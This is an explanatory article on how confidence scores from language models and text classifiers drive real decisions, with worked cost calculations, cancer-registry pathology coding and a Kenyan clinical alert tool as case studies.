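# How uncertainty estimates from language models are used in real decisions

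## How a confidence score becomes a decision

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so people who use these models often want a signal of how likely an answer is to be wrong. That signal can be a number, a hedge ("I am not very sure") or a refusal to answer. The number is usually called a confidence score, and a higher score should mean a more reliable answer.

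A confidence score matters because people and systems act on it. A cancer registry can file a report automatically when the score is high and send the report to a clerk when the score is low. A search engine can withhold an answer when the score is low. A physician can use the score to decide whether to look the matter up.

*Confidence as Control*, a Carnegie Mellon University survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues, examines what systems do with confidence scores, whereas most research on the subject concerns the scores themselves. The survey describes all such systems with one sequence. The system assigns a score to a unit such as a single claim, a whole answer or a choice between two models. It may then rescale the score or compare it with a cut-off. A policy turns the result into an action, which changes the situation for the next decision. On this view, a confidence score is a control signal,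 much like the temperature reading that switches a boiler on, and its usefulness depends on the whole sequence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how well scores match outcomes. When scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. A score can easily have one without the other, and Wang and Zhang (2026) ask for both in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

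Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and gives every answer a confidence score of 80%. Its calibration is perfect, but the score can't be used to find the 20 errors because it is the same for every answer. Any cut-off would accept or reject all 100. Now suppose the 80 right answers score 99% and the 20 wrong ones score 98%. Discrimination is perfect, and a cut-off between the two scores would reject only the wrong answers. But anyone who took the 98% at face value would expect nearly all of those 20 answers to be right.

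Researchers commonly measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. To measure calibration, researchers group the answers into bands by score and find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers. The average of these gaps is the calibration error, which is ideally zero.

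Both measures depend on the answers being marked correctly. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the answers to 455 questions from a popular trivia set and found that the automatic marking was often wrong. These errors greatly affected which systems scored best.

### Where the score comes from

There are many ways to compute a confidence score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) includes 27 of them in a benchmark on medical consultation alone. Most draw on one of four sources.

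Token probability is the confidence score that takes the least extra computation. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model already computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives long answers low scores even when the model was hardly in doubt at any token. Ten tokens at 95% each, for example, come to 60%. The score can also be too low because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If "Paris" has a probability of 50% and "It is Paris" 40%, either one alone understates the support for the answer. Estienne and colleagues show mathematically that the decision to accept or reject an answer should depend on the probability of its meaning, summed over all the wordings.

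A common way around both problems is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to the single token "True". Estienne and colleagues compared this score with the probability the model gave to the text of the answer, using Ministral-3-8B, a small model. The two scores ranked the same answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 90% and 88% respectively, but their calibration errors, which AUROC does not measure, were 6 and 31 points.

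Many users cannot access token probabilities. In documentation from July 2025, Microsoft listed them as unsupported on its cloud service for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect for GPT-5 series models.

Verbalized confidence requires only the model's text output, because the model states how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks it to pick one of ten classes from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without explanation. Asking for confidence adds a few tokens or one extra call.

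Stated confidence scores can be far too high. Wang and Zhang asked four models to state their confidence in their answers to three sets of open-ended questions. On questions that require facts from several documents, the small model Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 64 points on average. Verbal hedges, which the researchers converted into numbers, did somewhat worse overall than stated numbers. When the prompt required a model to spread its confidence over several candidate answers, including "none of the above", the average calibration error across all the models and question sets fell from 23 points to 14. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which summarizes the research, concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

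A model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. To measure sampling agreement, the developer asks the question several times with some randomness switched on and uses the share of matching answers as the score. If the answers are free text, a second model has to judge which ones mean the same thing. Five runs take roughly five times as much computation as one, and *CLSGen* (2026) identifies this extra computation as the shared drawback of all methods that rely on repetition.

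Wang and Zhang found that asking a model the same question repeatedly usually improved its confidence scores. Scores based on agreement between the answers reached an average AUROC of 76 to 78%, against 72% for a single stated score. Asking for a stated score five times and combining the results raised the AUROC to 81% and cut the calibration error from 23 points to 12. But on questions about a given passage, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, a single stated score was off by only 1 point. Repetition raised that error to 11 points, probably because a few stray answers dragged down scores that had been about right. Repetition also can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, which the assurance company DNV wrote for industry users, warns that consistent responses are not the same as reliable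 knowledge.

The remaining source is a separate model trained to predict errors. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) describes a simple one, called a probe. The researchers paired each of 400 medical exam questions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and recorded a language model's internal activity as it read each pair. They then trained a basic statistical classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using those recordings. The probe is fast to use because it needs only one pass through the model and no generated text. However, it requires labelled examples for training and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

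Across four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probe had an average AUROC of 78% on new questions of the same kind. It ranked answers better than sampling agreement did, but on the two larger models it did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes", a method that requires no training data. The probe's raw scores were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of 34 points. A standard rescaling fitted on labelled cases reduced this to about 14 points.

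### Showing, abstaining, deferring

A system can show the confidence score to a person, who then makes the decision. It can also abstain, giving no answer when the score is too low, or defer, passing the case to a person or to a stronger and more expensive model.

When a system only displays a confidence score, the reader chooses the threshold for acting on it, perhaps without noticing, and may choose a different one on a busy afternoon. For a system to abstain or defer, someone must set the threshold beforehand. The system then acts on outputs that score above the threshold and abstains or defers on the rest. This is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score separates correct from incorrect outputs well.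 An error rate means very little without the coverage, because a system can make almost no errors by answering only the easiest questions.

A system that can defer to a stronger model also has to decide when to check the confidence score. Li and colleagues distinguish systems that choose a model before any model has answered from systems that let the weaker model answer and then judge the result. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a design for language models on local machines in which probes can do either. After the model answers, its internal state reflects the answer as well as the question, and the probe predicts errors better. But checking at that point requires a full answer from each model being judged, while checking earlier lets the system skip a model after little more computation than it takes to read the question.

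A score that suits one of these uses may not suit another. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that generates several answers to one question and takes a weighted vote. This system needs a score that separates better answers from worse ones within that question, and overall calibration matters much less. They also note that stated confidence can work reasonably well when a model answers questions but be too high when the same kind of model grades other outputs. They conclude that a score should be evaluated for the action it controls, because no single measure is adequate for every use.

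### The cost rule

Where should the threshold lie? Let p be the probability that an output is right. If the system acts on the output without review, it runs a risk of 1 − p of an error, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays the cost of the review. Assume for now that reviewers always get the case right. Then the system should act automatically when

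(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of review.

Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, skipping the review costs less on average when (1 − p) × 100 < 5, which means p must be above 95%. With the same model, the threshold rises to 99.5% if an error costs $1,000 and falls to 75% if it costs $20. The right threshold depends on these costs, and a software default such as 50% or 90% is not based on the user's costs.

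Chow set out the rule in 1957, in a paper on character recognition, and Estienne and colleagues build on it. It works only if the score is calibrated, so that it can stand in for p. If outputs with a score of 95% are right only 80% of the time, each carries an expected error cost of 20, yet the rule still skips a review that would cost 5. If the score is badly calibrated but ranks outputs well, an organisation can stop treating it as a probability, test different cut-offs on cases with known answers, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. That cut-off is suited to similar cases and the same costs.

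This dependence on costs makes scores hard to compare, because a developer seldom knows what a review will cost each customer. Many researchers avoid the problem by averaging the selective risk over all thresholds. Estienne and colleagues object that this average depends only on the ranking, so it cannot penalize a score whose values are far too high. Their measure averages the cost of the rule's decisions over all possible review costs, and a setting controls how heavily confident errors count.

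The choice of measure can change which confidence estimate looks better. On the hand-checked trivia questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model from 2025, scored about the same on the ranking measure whether it stated its confidence (0.024) or the researchers computed it from token probabilities (0.025). On the new measure, in the setting recommended for high stakes, stated confidence scored 0.46 and token probability 0.27. Lower is better on both measures. The second comparison is the relevant one for a buyer who applies the cost rule directly, but the first is adequate for one who tunes a cut-off on local cases. Estienne and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit the latter group.

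### One thousand cases

A hypothetical system processes 1,000 cases. An error again costs 100 and a review 5, so the threshold is 95%. 600 outputs score above the threshold, so coverage is 60%. Of these, 12 are wrong, which gives a selective risk of 2%. The other 400 score below the threshold, and 100 of them are wrong. The score is good by ordinary standards, since the error rate below the threshold is 25%, more than twelve times the rate above it.

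| What happens | Errors that remain | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 112 | 11,200 | 0 | 11,200 |
| Reviewers see all 1,000 and catch every error | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reviewers see the 400 and catch every error | 12 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Reviewers see the 400 and wave through 40 of the 100 errors | 52 | 5,200 | 2,000 | 7,200 |

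If the reviewers catch every error, using the score reduces the total from 11,200 to 3,200, which is 1,800 less than reviewing everything. That 1,800 is the value of the score's discrimination, its ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A score of 88.8% on every output would be perfectly calibrated, since 888 of the 1,000 are right, but every output would then fall below the threshold and go to review.

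In the last row, the reviewers miss 40 errors, and the total cost more than doubles to 7,200. The scores, coverage and selective risk are unchanged, so a test of the model alone would show no difference between the two situations. Catching the 40 missed errors would save 4,000, while a perfect score for the upper group would remove its 12 remaining errors and save 1,200. If reviewers found fewer than 20 of the 100 errors, the review would save less than the 2,000 it costs.

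Weak review also lowers the confidence threshold below which review is worth paying for. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors they see, a review removes only 60% of the expected cost of an error. Review is then worth paying for only when (1 − p) × 60 exceeds 5, which puts the threshold at about 92%, so fewer answers should be reviewed when reviews are poor. This calculation also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. Of the 400 answers, 300 are right, and if reviewers wrongly changed one in fifty of those, they would add 6 errors, which would cost another 600.

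Reviewers miss errors for many reasons, including haste and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. Experiments have measured this bias in physicians who received wrong advice from a language model. Reviewers are exposed to it when they see the model's answer before forming their own opinion, and the cost rule does not include a term for it.

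Threshold gaming means choosing a cut-off, or tuning a system against one, so that the measured result looks good but the cut-off no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a contract requires an error rate below 1% among automated cases. The system above, with an error rate of 2%, would fail. Its supplier could pass by raising the threshold until only the 100 safest cases remained automated, but the customer would then pay for 900 reviews. A benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers encourages lowering the threshold instead, because a guess can never score worse than an abstention.

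Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to tune a score and the cases on which the system uses it. A new hospital, a new form of report or a new version of the model can cause it. If the error rate above the threshold rises from 2% to 8%, the 600 automatic cases contain 48 errors instead of 12. The total then rises from 3,200 to 6,800 even with perfect reviewers, because reviewers never see those cases. Writing style can matter too. Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on the same medical facts written as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. For one of the four language models, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

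## Cancer registries that code pathology reports automatically

A cancer registry records every cancer diagnosed in its area. Much of its information comes from pathology reports, in which a doctor describes tissue taken from a patient. In the United States, the 18 registries in the National Cancer Institute's SEER programme cover about 48% of the population and more than 850,000 new cases a year, according to a March 2024 presentation by the institute. Registries have largely converted the reports into standard codes by hand. Software now codes roughly three in ten reports without a human reader and abstains on the rest, which people code.

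The software comes from MOSSAIC, a joint project of the institute and the US Department of Energy. Its models are text classifiers that pick codes from fixed lists. Unlike chat models, they cannot write text or answer questions. Researchers trained them on millions of reports to which registry staff had already assigned codes. For each report, a classifier gives every possible code a probability, and these probabilities serve the same purpose as token probabilities in a language model.

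### How a report moves through the system

Two classifiers handle each report. The first, OncoID, predicts whether the report concerns a reportable cancer, meaning one the registry must record. If the prediction is no, the system uses the report only to update the information it holds on an existing patient. Some registries then delete the report.

The second classifier, OncoIE, fills in five fields:

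- site, the organ where the cancer began (70 codes)
- subsite, the part of that organ (324 codes)
- histology, the type of tumour seen under the microscope (626 codes)
- laterality, the side of the body (7 codes)
- behaviour, such as whether the tumour is invasive (4 codes)

SEER's user manual, *Screening for Reportability* (2025), gives the rules for using OncoIE's confidence flags. OncoIE returns one flag for the whole report and one for each field. When the whole-report flag is on, the system codes the report automatically. Accuracy for these reports exceeds 97% for each field and for all the fields together. If that flag is off but the classifier is confident about each field separately, the system can still enter the codes, and staff check a random sample of these reports for quality. Staff code all other reports. A registry can also require manual review of certain combinations of site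 and histology, whatever the confidence.

When a report reaches a staff member, the screen shows up to three suggested codes for each field, with a score beside each. The manual warns that these scores only rank the suggestions and are not probabilities. All three suggestions may be wrong, so a high score is not a reason to skip checking.

### Training a classifier to abstain

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, describe how a classifier can learn to abstain. They added an "abstain" option to the list of codes for each field. No report in the training data carries that label. Instead, the researchers changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

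loss = (1 − q) × L + α × log(1 / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability that the classifier assigns to abstaining, L is the ordinary penalty for its predictions among the real codes, and α sets the penalty for abstaining. Raising q shrinks the first term and increases the second. For a single report, some abstention lowers the loss only when L is greater than α.

With α = 1 and natural logarithms, L is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the correct code a probability of 90%, and abstaining would only raise the loss. If it gives the correct code 10%, L is about 2.3, and the loss is lowest when q is about 57%. Over many reports, the classifier learns to abstain on the kinds of wording that came with large penalties in training, so it can still abstain once the system is in use and nobody supplies the correct code.

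The training software adjusts α until the classifier reaches a target, such as 97% accuracy on the reports it still codes. With the same α, the classifier may abstain more or less often on other data. Dhaubhadel and colleagues trained their 2020 version on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, where it abstained on 39% of reports for histology and got 90% of the rest right. On reports from Utah and New Jersey, with α unchanged, it abstained on 47% and got 88% of the rest right, so the additional abstentions only partly offset the distribution shift.

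A simpler method leaves the classifier unchanged and sets a threshold on its output probabilities. In January 2024, Peluso, Danciu and colleagues compared the two methods in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*. They tried four confidence scores, including the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the highest probability divided by a measure of the probabilities' spread. They trained on 1.86 million reports from five registries, chose the thresholds on a separate set, and tested them on 371,820 newer reports.

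Thresholding did slightly better than the abstaining classifier. For subsite, both methods reached 98% accuracy on the reports they coded. The best threshold method coded 138,949 reports and the abstaining classifier coded 134,152, a difference of 1.3 percentage points in coverage. The reports coded by the threshold method also covered more of the 312 subsites (132 versus 108). On data from California and New Mexico, which neither method was trained on, the best threshold method again sent fewer reports to staff.

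The practical difference is larger than those margins suggest, because a registry can change a threshold in moments but must retrain the abstaining classifier to give it a new target. In the 2020 results, an ordinary classifier was just as accurate on the reports that the abstaining classifier coded (98.8% against 98.75% for site). So the special training had helped to identify the difficult reports but had not improved the codes on the easy ones.

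### The price of 97% accuracy

Peluso and colleagues explain that the 97% target is roughly the accuracy of human registrars. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) measured how much meeting this target reduces coverage, using 1.04 million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky.

| Field | Accuracy if every report gets a code | Share of reports coded at the 97% target |
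|---|---|---|
| Site | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 28.0% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 21.5% |
| Laterality | 91.7% | 78.5% |
| Behaviour | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| All five together | 52.2% | 12.7% |

When histology codes had to be 97% accurate, the classifier coded histology for only about 22% of reports. Even fewer, about 13%, had all five fields coded, because the classifier abstains on different reports for different fields. A registry that needs complete records gains little from a high-confidence site code if the histology is missing.

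The official figures for the live system are higher. The National Cancer Institute reported in March 2024 that 19 registries were coding 23 to 27% of reports automatically, with more than 98% accuracy across all fields. It said this saved about 14,000 hours of staff time a year, and it aimed to reach 50% of reports by the end of 2024. That September, *AI in Medicine* (Hanson, 2024), a presentation from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave a share of about 32%, or some 270,000 reports, across 22 registries, although another slide still showed the older range. *PathLlama* (Krawczuk, Gounley and colleagues, 2025) reported approximately 30%, well short of the 50% goal.

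These numbers are compatible with the 13% in the experiment because the live system uses a different network, trained on 2.5 million reports, and its final predictions also take into account other reports on the same case. But the presentations give only overall accuracy, and the experiment suggests that a breakdown by cancer type matters a great deal.

A target for average accuracy also differs from the cost rule, which determines whether each individual report is worth reviewing. The target sets no limit on the error rate in the worst group of accepted reports. Suppose the system codes 100 reports, 80 from a group with 99% accuracy and 20 from a group with 89%. The average is 97%, so the system meets its target. Yet about one in nine reports in the weaker group is wrong, and a registry that considers errors very harmful would want a person to read those 20.

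### Which reports go to staff

Many of the reports on which the classifier abstains describe cancer that has spread. The registry codes the organ where a cancer began, but a report on a lung biopsy may describe breast cancer that has reached the lung. In their 2020 paper, Dhaubhadel and colleagues compared 320 lung cancer reports that the classifier had coded correctly for site with 320 on which it had abstained. Words beginning with "metast" appeared in 40% of the correctly coded reports and 65% of the others. Reports that discussed several organs also caused abstention. The paper names mentions of lymph nodes as another cause, but the word counts support this less clearly, since "lymph" was more common in the correctly coded reports for all three cancers studied.

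Some pathology reports lack the information needed to code the tumour. Registrars assign one set of codes to each tumour, often after reading several documents, and every report on that tumour carries those codes in the training data. The official coding rules sometimes require the registrar to find out how a physician confirmed the diagnosis or treated the patient, which the pathology report may not mention. Histology is also difficult because some codes are narrower versions of others. Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are both types of non-small cell carcinoma, but the classifier treats all three as unrelated.

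The 2025 classifier abstained most often on rare and mixed tumours. At the 97% target, it abstained on 60% of reports on ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, and on 97.6% of reports on the less common breast cancers that Dhaubhadel and colleagues grouped as "other classes". The rate for the equivalent group in lung cancer was 96.2%. If staff code the remaining reports well, these cancers still enter the registry correctly, but no faster than before. Nearly all the saved labour comes from common cancers.

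Even with abstention, the classifier can miscode rare types. It abstained on 94.1% of the 9,258 reports on mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma of the breast. It coded the other 5.9%, about 550 reports, but never as mixed carcinoma, so a researcher who counted mixed tumours from the automatic codes alone would find none. These errors barely affect the overall accuracy because the classifier also coded about 77,000 ductal carcinoma reports, nearly all correctly. Some of the 550 errors may be due more to the labels than to the classifier. In one example from the paper, the report describes only ductal carcinoma, and the registrar presumably learned of the lobular part elsewhere.

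A language model may help with such cases. Krawczuk and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on about four million registry reports to assign the same five codes. It scored only slightly higher than the network now in use on a measure dominated by common codes, but markedly higher for subsite, laterality and histology on a measure that gives every code equal weight. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show how many more reports such a model could code at 97%.

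A newer MOSSAIC classifier, which looks for metastasis (cancer that has spread), also abstains on some reports. Hanson describes a test on 60,471 reports from four registries, labeled by registry staff. The classifier deferred a report to people when the highest probability it gave any category was below 95.5%, which happened for 27% of reports. Its recall, the share of reports in a category that it identifies correctly, averaged 89% on all reports and 97% on those it kept. Llama 3 8B, which had no extra training and had to label every report, reached 82%.

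The classifier deferred 48% of the reports with metastasis, compared with 18% of those without it. A registry using it to find metastatic disease would therefore still need people to read almost half of the reports that show it, and the 97% applies only to the easier reports that were not deferred. The classifier also deferred 69% of the reports that staff had marked as unclear, which is what a registry would want. As of September 2024, it was being tested and was not yet part of the live system.

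### A filter moves from Seattle to Kentucky

The developers trained OncoID, the filter at the start of the workflow, on reports from the Seattle registry, which had kept both reportable and non-reportable ones. To check whether its performance declined over time, they trained one version on reports from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on reports from 2021 and 2022. Its accuracy was 99.65%, compared with 99.78% for a version tested on a random selection from all years. The National Cancer Institute concluded that there was no drift, though all of those reports came from Seattle.

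Kentucky's registry began using the Seattle model in November 2023. Until then, an outside company's filter had removed non-reportable reports before they reached the registry, using rules the registry could not inspect. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had been 98.6% accurate in Seattle, but in Kentucky it passed large numbers of reports that contained nothing the registry needed, and staff had to read them all.

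The researchers kept the network's design but trained a new model from scratch on 1.38 million Kentucky reports, then compared the old and new models on 418,166 other reports from the state. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reportable reports that the filter passes to staff, and the false-negative rate is the share of reportable ones that it rejects. False negatives are worse, because no one may ever read a rejected report. So the researchers trained versions with different weights on the two classes and chose the one with the fewest missed cases among those with a false-positive rate below 10%.

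| Model and weighting | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle model, 10 to 1 (in use in Kentucky) | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| Kentucky model, no weighting | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Kentucky model, 15 to 1 (chosen) | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Kentucky model, 30 to 1 | 12.8% | 0.2% |

False alarms fell from about 48,000 reports to 25,448, and missed reports fell from about 1,500 to 478. The unweighted version had the best balance of errors by the usual summary measure, but it would have missed eight times as many reportable cases as the chosen one. These results come from held-out data, so they show how much reading the new model could save, not actual savings.

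The published error rates show that performance at a chosen cut-off changed between Seattle and Kentucky, but they do not directly test calibration. The Seattle model's scores may have been badly calibrated for Kentucky, which a new cut-off could have corrected, or they may have ranked the reports badly. The error rates are not enough to tell which. Retraining reduced both kinds of error at once, so it did more than trade one for the other.

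The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers built the test set. About half the reports in it were ones that the Seattle model had already rejected in live use. No person had checked these, and the researchers counted them all as non-reportable. Including them made the test more like the registry's real intake, but it favours the Seattle model, which was scored against its own earlier decisions. It disagreed with 1.8% of them only because the software that extracts the text had since changed. On the reports that a person had labelled, the false-positive rate was 81.9% for the Seattle model and 29.0% for the Kentucky one. Both rates are higher than would be expected in daily work, because nearly all the easy negatives had already been filtered out, but the gap between the models is clear with or without the unchecked reports.

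### The audit of the labels

The human labels also had problems. A single specialist had assigned them quickly, with instructions to keep any report that might describe a reportable cancer. Hands and colleagues therefore drew 600 reports at random from the test set, 300 with each label. Two other specialists independently read each report in full, and a third settled their disagreements.

The reviewers found that 62 of the 300 reports labelled reportable, about one in five, were not. Only one of the 300 labelled non-reportable was reportable. The Kentucky model had passed 61 of the 62 wrongly labelled reportable, so it had apparently learned the first specialist's caution.

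These errors make the published false-positive rate look too low. If one in five reportable labels is wrong across the whole test set, about 32,000 more reports are non-reportable, and the model passed nearly all of them. Its false-positive rate would then be about 19% instead of 9.7%. The Seattle model's rate would probably rise too, because it also passed nearly everything with a reportable label. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers and the first specialist disagreed partly because they defined "reportable" differently. The reviewers judged each report strictly on its own text, while the first specialist was trying not to miss a case.

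The audit included 243 of the Seattle model's rejections that no one had previously checked, and reviewers found no reportable cancer in any of them. But a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 1%. Across the roughly 208,000 such reports in the test set, that rate would mean some 2,000 missed reports, more than the study counted in total for the Seattle model. A registry that deletes rejected reports therefore needs to sample them regularly, and the SEER system has an option to set aside a random selection for review.

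The 478 reports that the Kentucky model missed look less serious after a check of 30 of them, in which the researchers found nothing reportable in 26. The other four contained reportable findings, all of them rare conditions, including an uncommon head and neck cancer and a benign brain condition. Among reports linked to a known cancer case, the model's miss rates were also highest for cancers that are rare in the Kentucky data, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum. The rates were 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer.

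## Clinical assistants that decide when to alert or hand over

AI Consult, a tool for primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a general-purpose language model to read a clinician's notes during the visit and rate them green, yellow or red. A red rating interrupts the clinician. Unlike the registry classifiers, which abstain when a score falls below a cut-off, AI Consult does not use such a score.

Penda Health runs the 16 clinics, which are in and around Nairobi. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. In July, Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said that the child would have gone home on any other day, and credited AI Consult with helping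 her.

### From a button to an automatic alert

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version, from February 2024, in which clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts to get feedback from GPT-4. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. In 62% of the records, clinicians had left their notes unchanged. The model had given harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes.

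Penda's internal audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, finding none in 100 cases would be extremely unlikely, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes the second version, which was introduced in January 2025 and runs automatically. When the clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the record system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a checkmark and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing,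 but they can still keep their original decision.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also chose the model for its speed, because advice from a slower reasoning model would have come too late to use.

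### A threshold written in words

Penda set the thresholds by describing each colour in the model's instructions and giving examples. Cases that should get a red include a child with a cough and difficulty breathing but no recorded breathing rate, a note with "no fever" beside a temperature of 40 °C, and an antibiotic for a confirmed viral illness. A four-year-old with mild stomach pain and no arm measurement (a check for malnutrition) should get a yellow.

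In early tests the model gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have required far more writing than the clinics were used to, and clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. So Penda told the model to be more lenient. This had the effect of raising a threshold, but Penda could only learn the result by trying the new instructions, whereas a registry can test a new cut-off on stored scores in advance.

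Independent physicians who did not know about the tool later graded a sample of visits from the written record. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error for each colour of the model's last rating.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
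| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Visits with worse colours more often had errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, but the colours did not predict errors in tests. Physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans that ended on green contained an error. Some of the mismatch between colours and errors comes from inconsistent ratings, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only moderately more often than chance.

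### Severity and confidence

AI Consult's colours are mainly a severity signal: they indicate how much harm could follow if the clinician changes nothing. A confidence score would indicate how likely the model's own rating is to be right. The two can point in opposite directions. By the logic of the cost rule, an alert is worth the interruption when

chance of an error × harm from the error > cost of the interruption.

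Suppose an interruption does 20 units of harm. A 5% chance of missed meningitis, with a harm of 1,000, has an expected harm of 50 and justifies an alert. A 90% chance of a needless cough medicine, with a harm of 10, has an expected harm of only 9, so it doesn't justify an alert even though the model assigns that error a much higher probability. A good severity alert can therefore be a false alarm most of the time, and a clinician who takes red to mean "almost certainly wrong" will lose faith in it. Korom and colleagues define red as a high probability or a high severity of harm, so the colour alone doesn't tell the clinician which applies.

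The instructions for checking diagnoses call for a yellow rating, and advice to get a scan or refer the patient, when a serious diagnosis such as appendicitis is plausible but unconfirmed. This rating reflects a different kind of uncertainty, about how well the record supports the clinician's diagnosis, but it still doesn't indicate how far to trust the model.

A confidence score on each alert would sometimes be useful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult in which a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinician saw the same red pop-up for all 1,000. A confidence score could have helped only if it had been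 lower for the 42 alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice.

### How often clinicians acted

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the model ran in the background without showing its ratings, so Penda could compare the share of visits "left in red" in the two groups. A visit was left in red if the last rating for at least one part of it was still red.

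At first the share was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. This was partly because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and some alerts came late or not at all. Penda fixed this, then began telling clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their peers, coaching them weekly and praising those who did well. The share fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. The clinicians with the highest rates slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool.

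The later trial offered no extra incentives. Of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in at most 195 of those, so in at least 521 they had followed it only partly or not at all. The panel approved of more than nine in ten alerts, so getting clinicians to act on the advice would have helped more than improving it.

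### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on patients

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate 5,666 of almost 40,000 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 34% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. During the first month, before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The model and the clinicians were the same in both periods, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the repairs and the campaign. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

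When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

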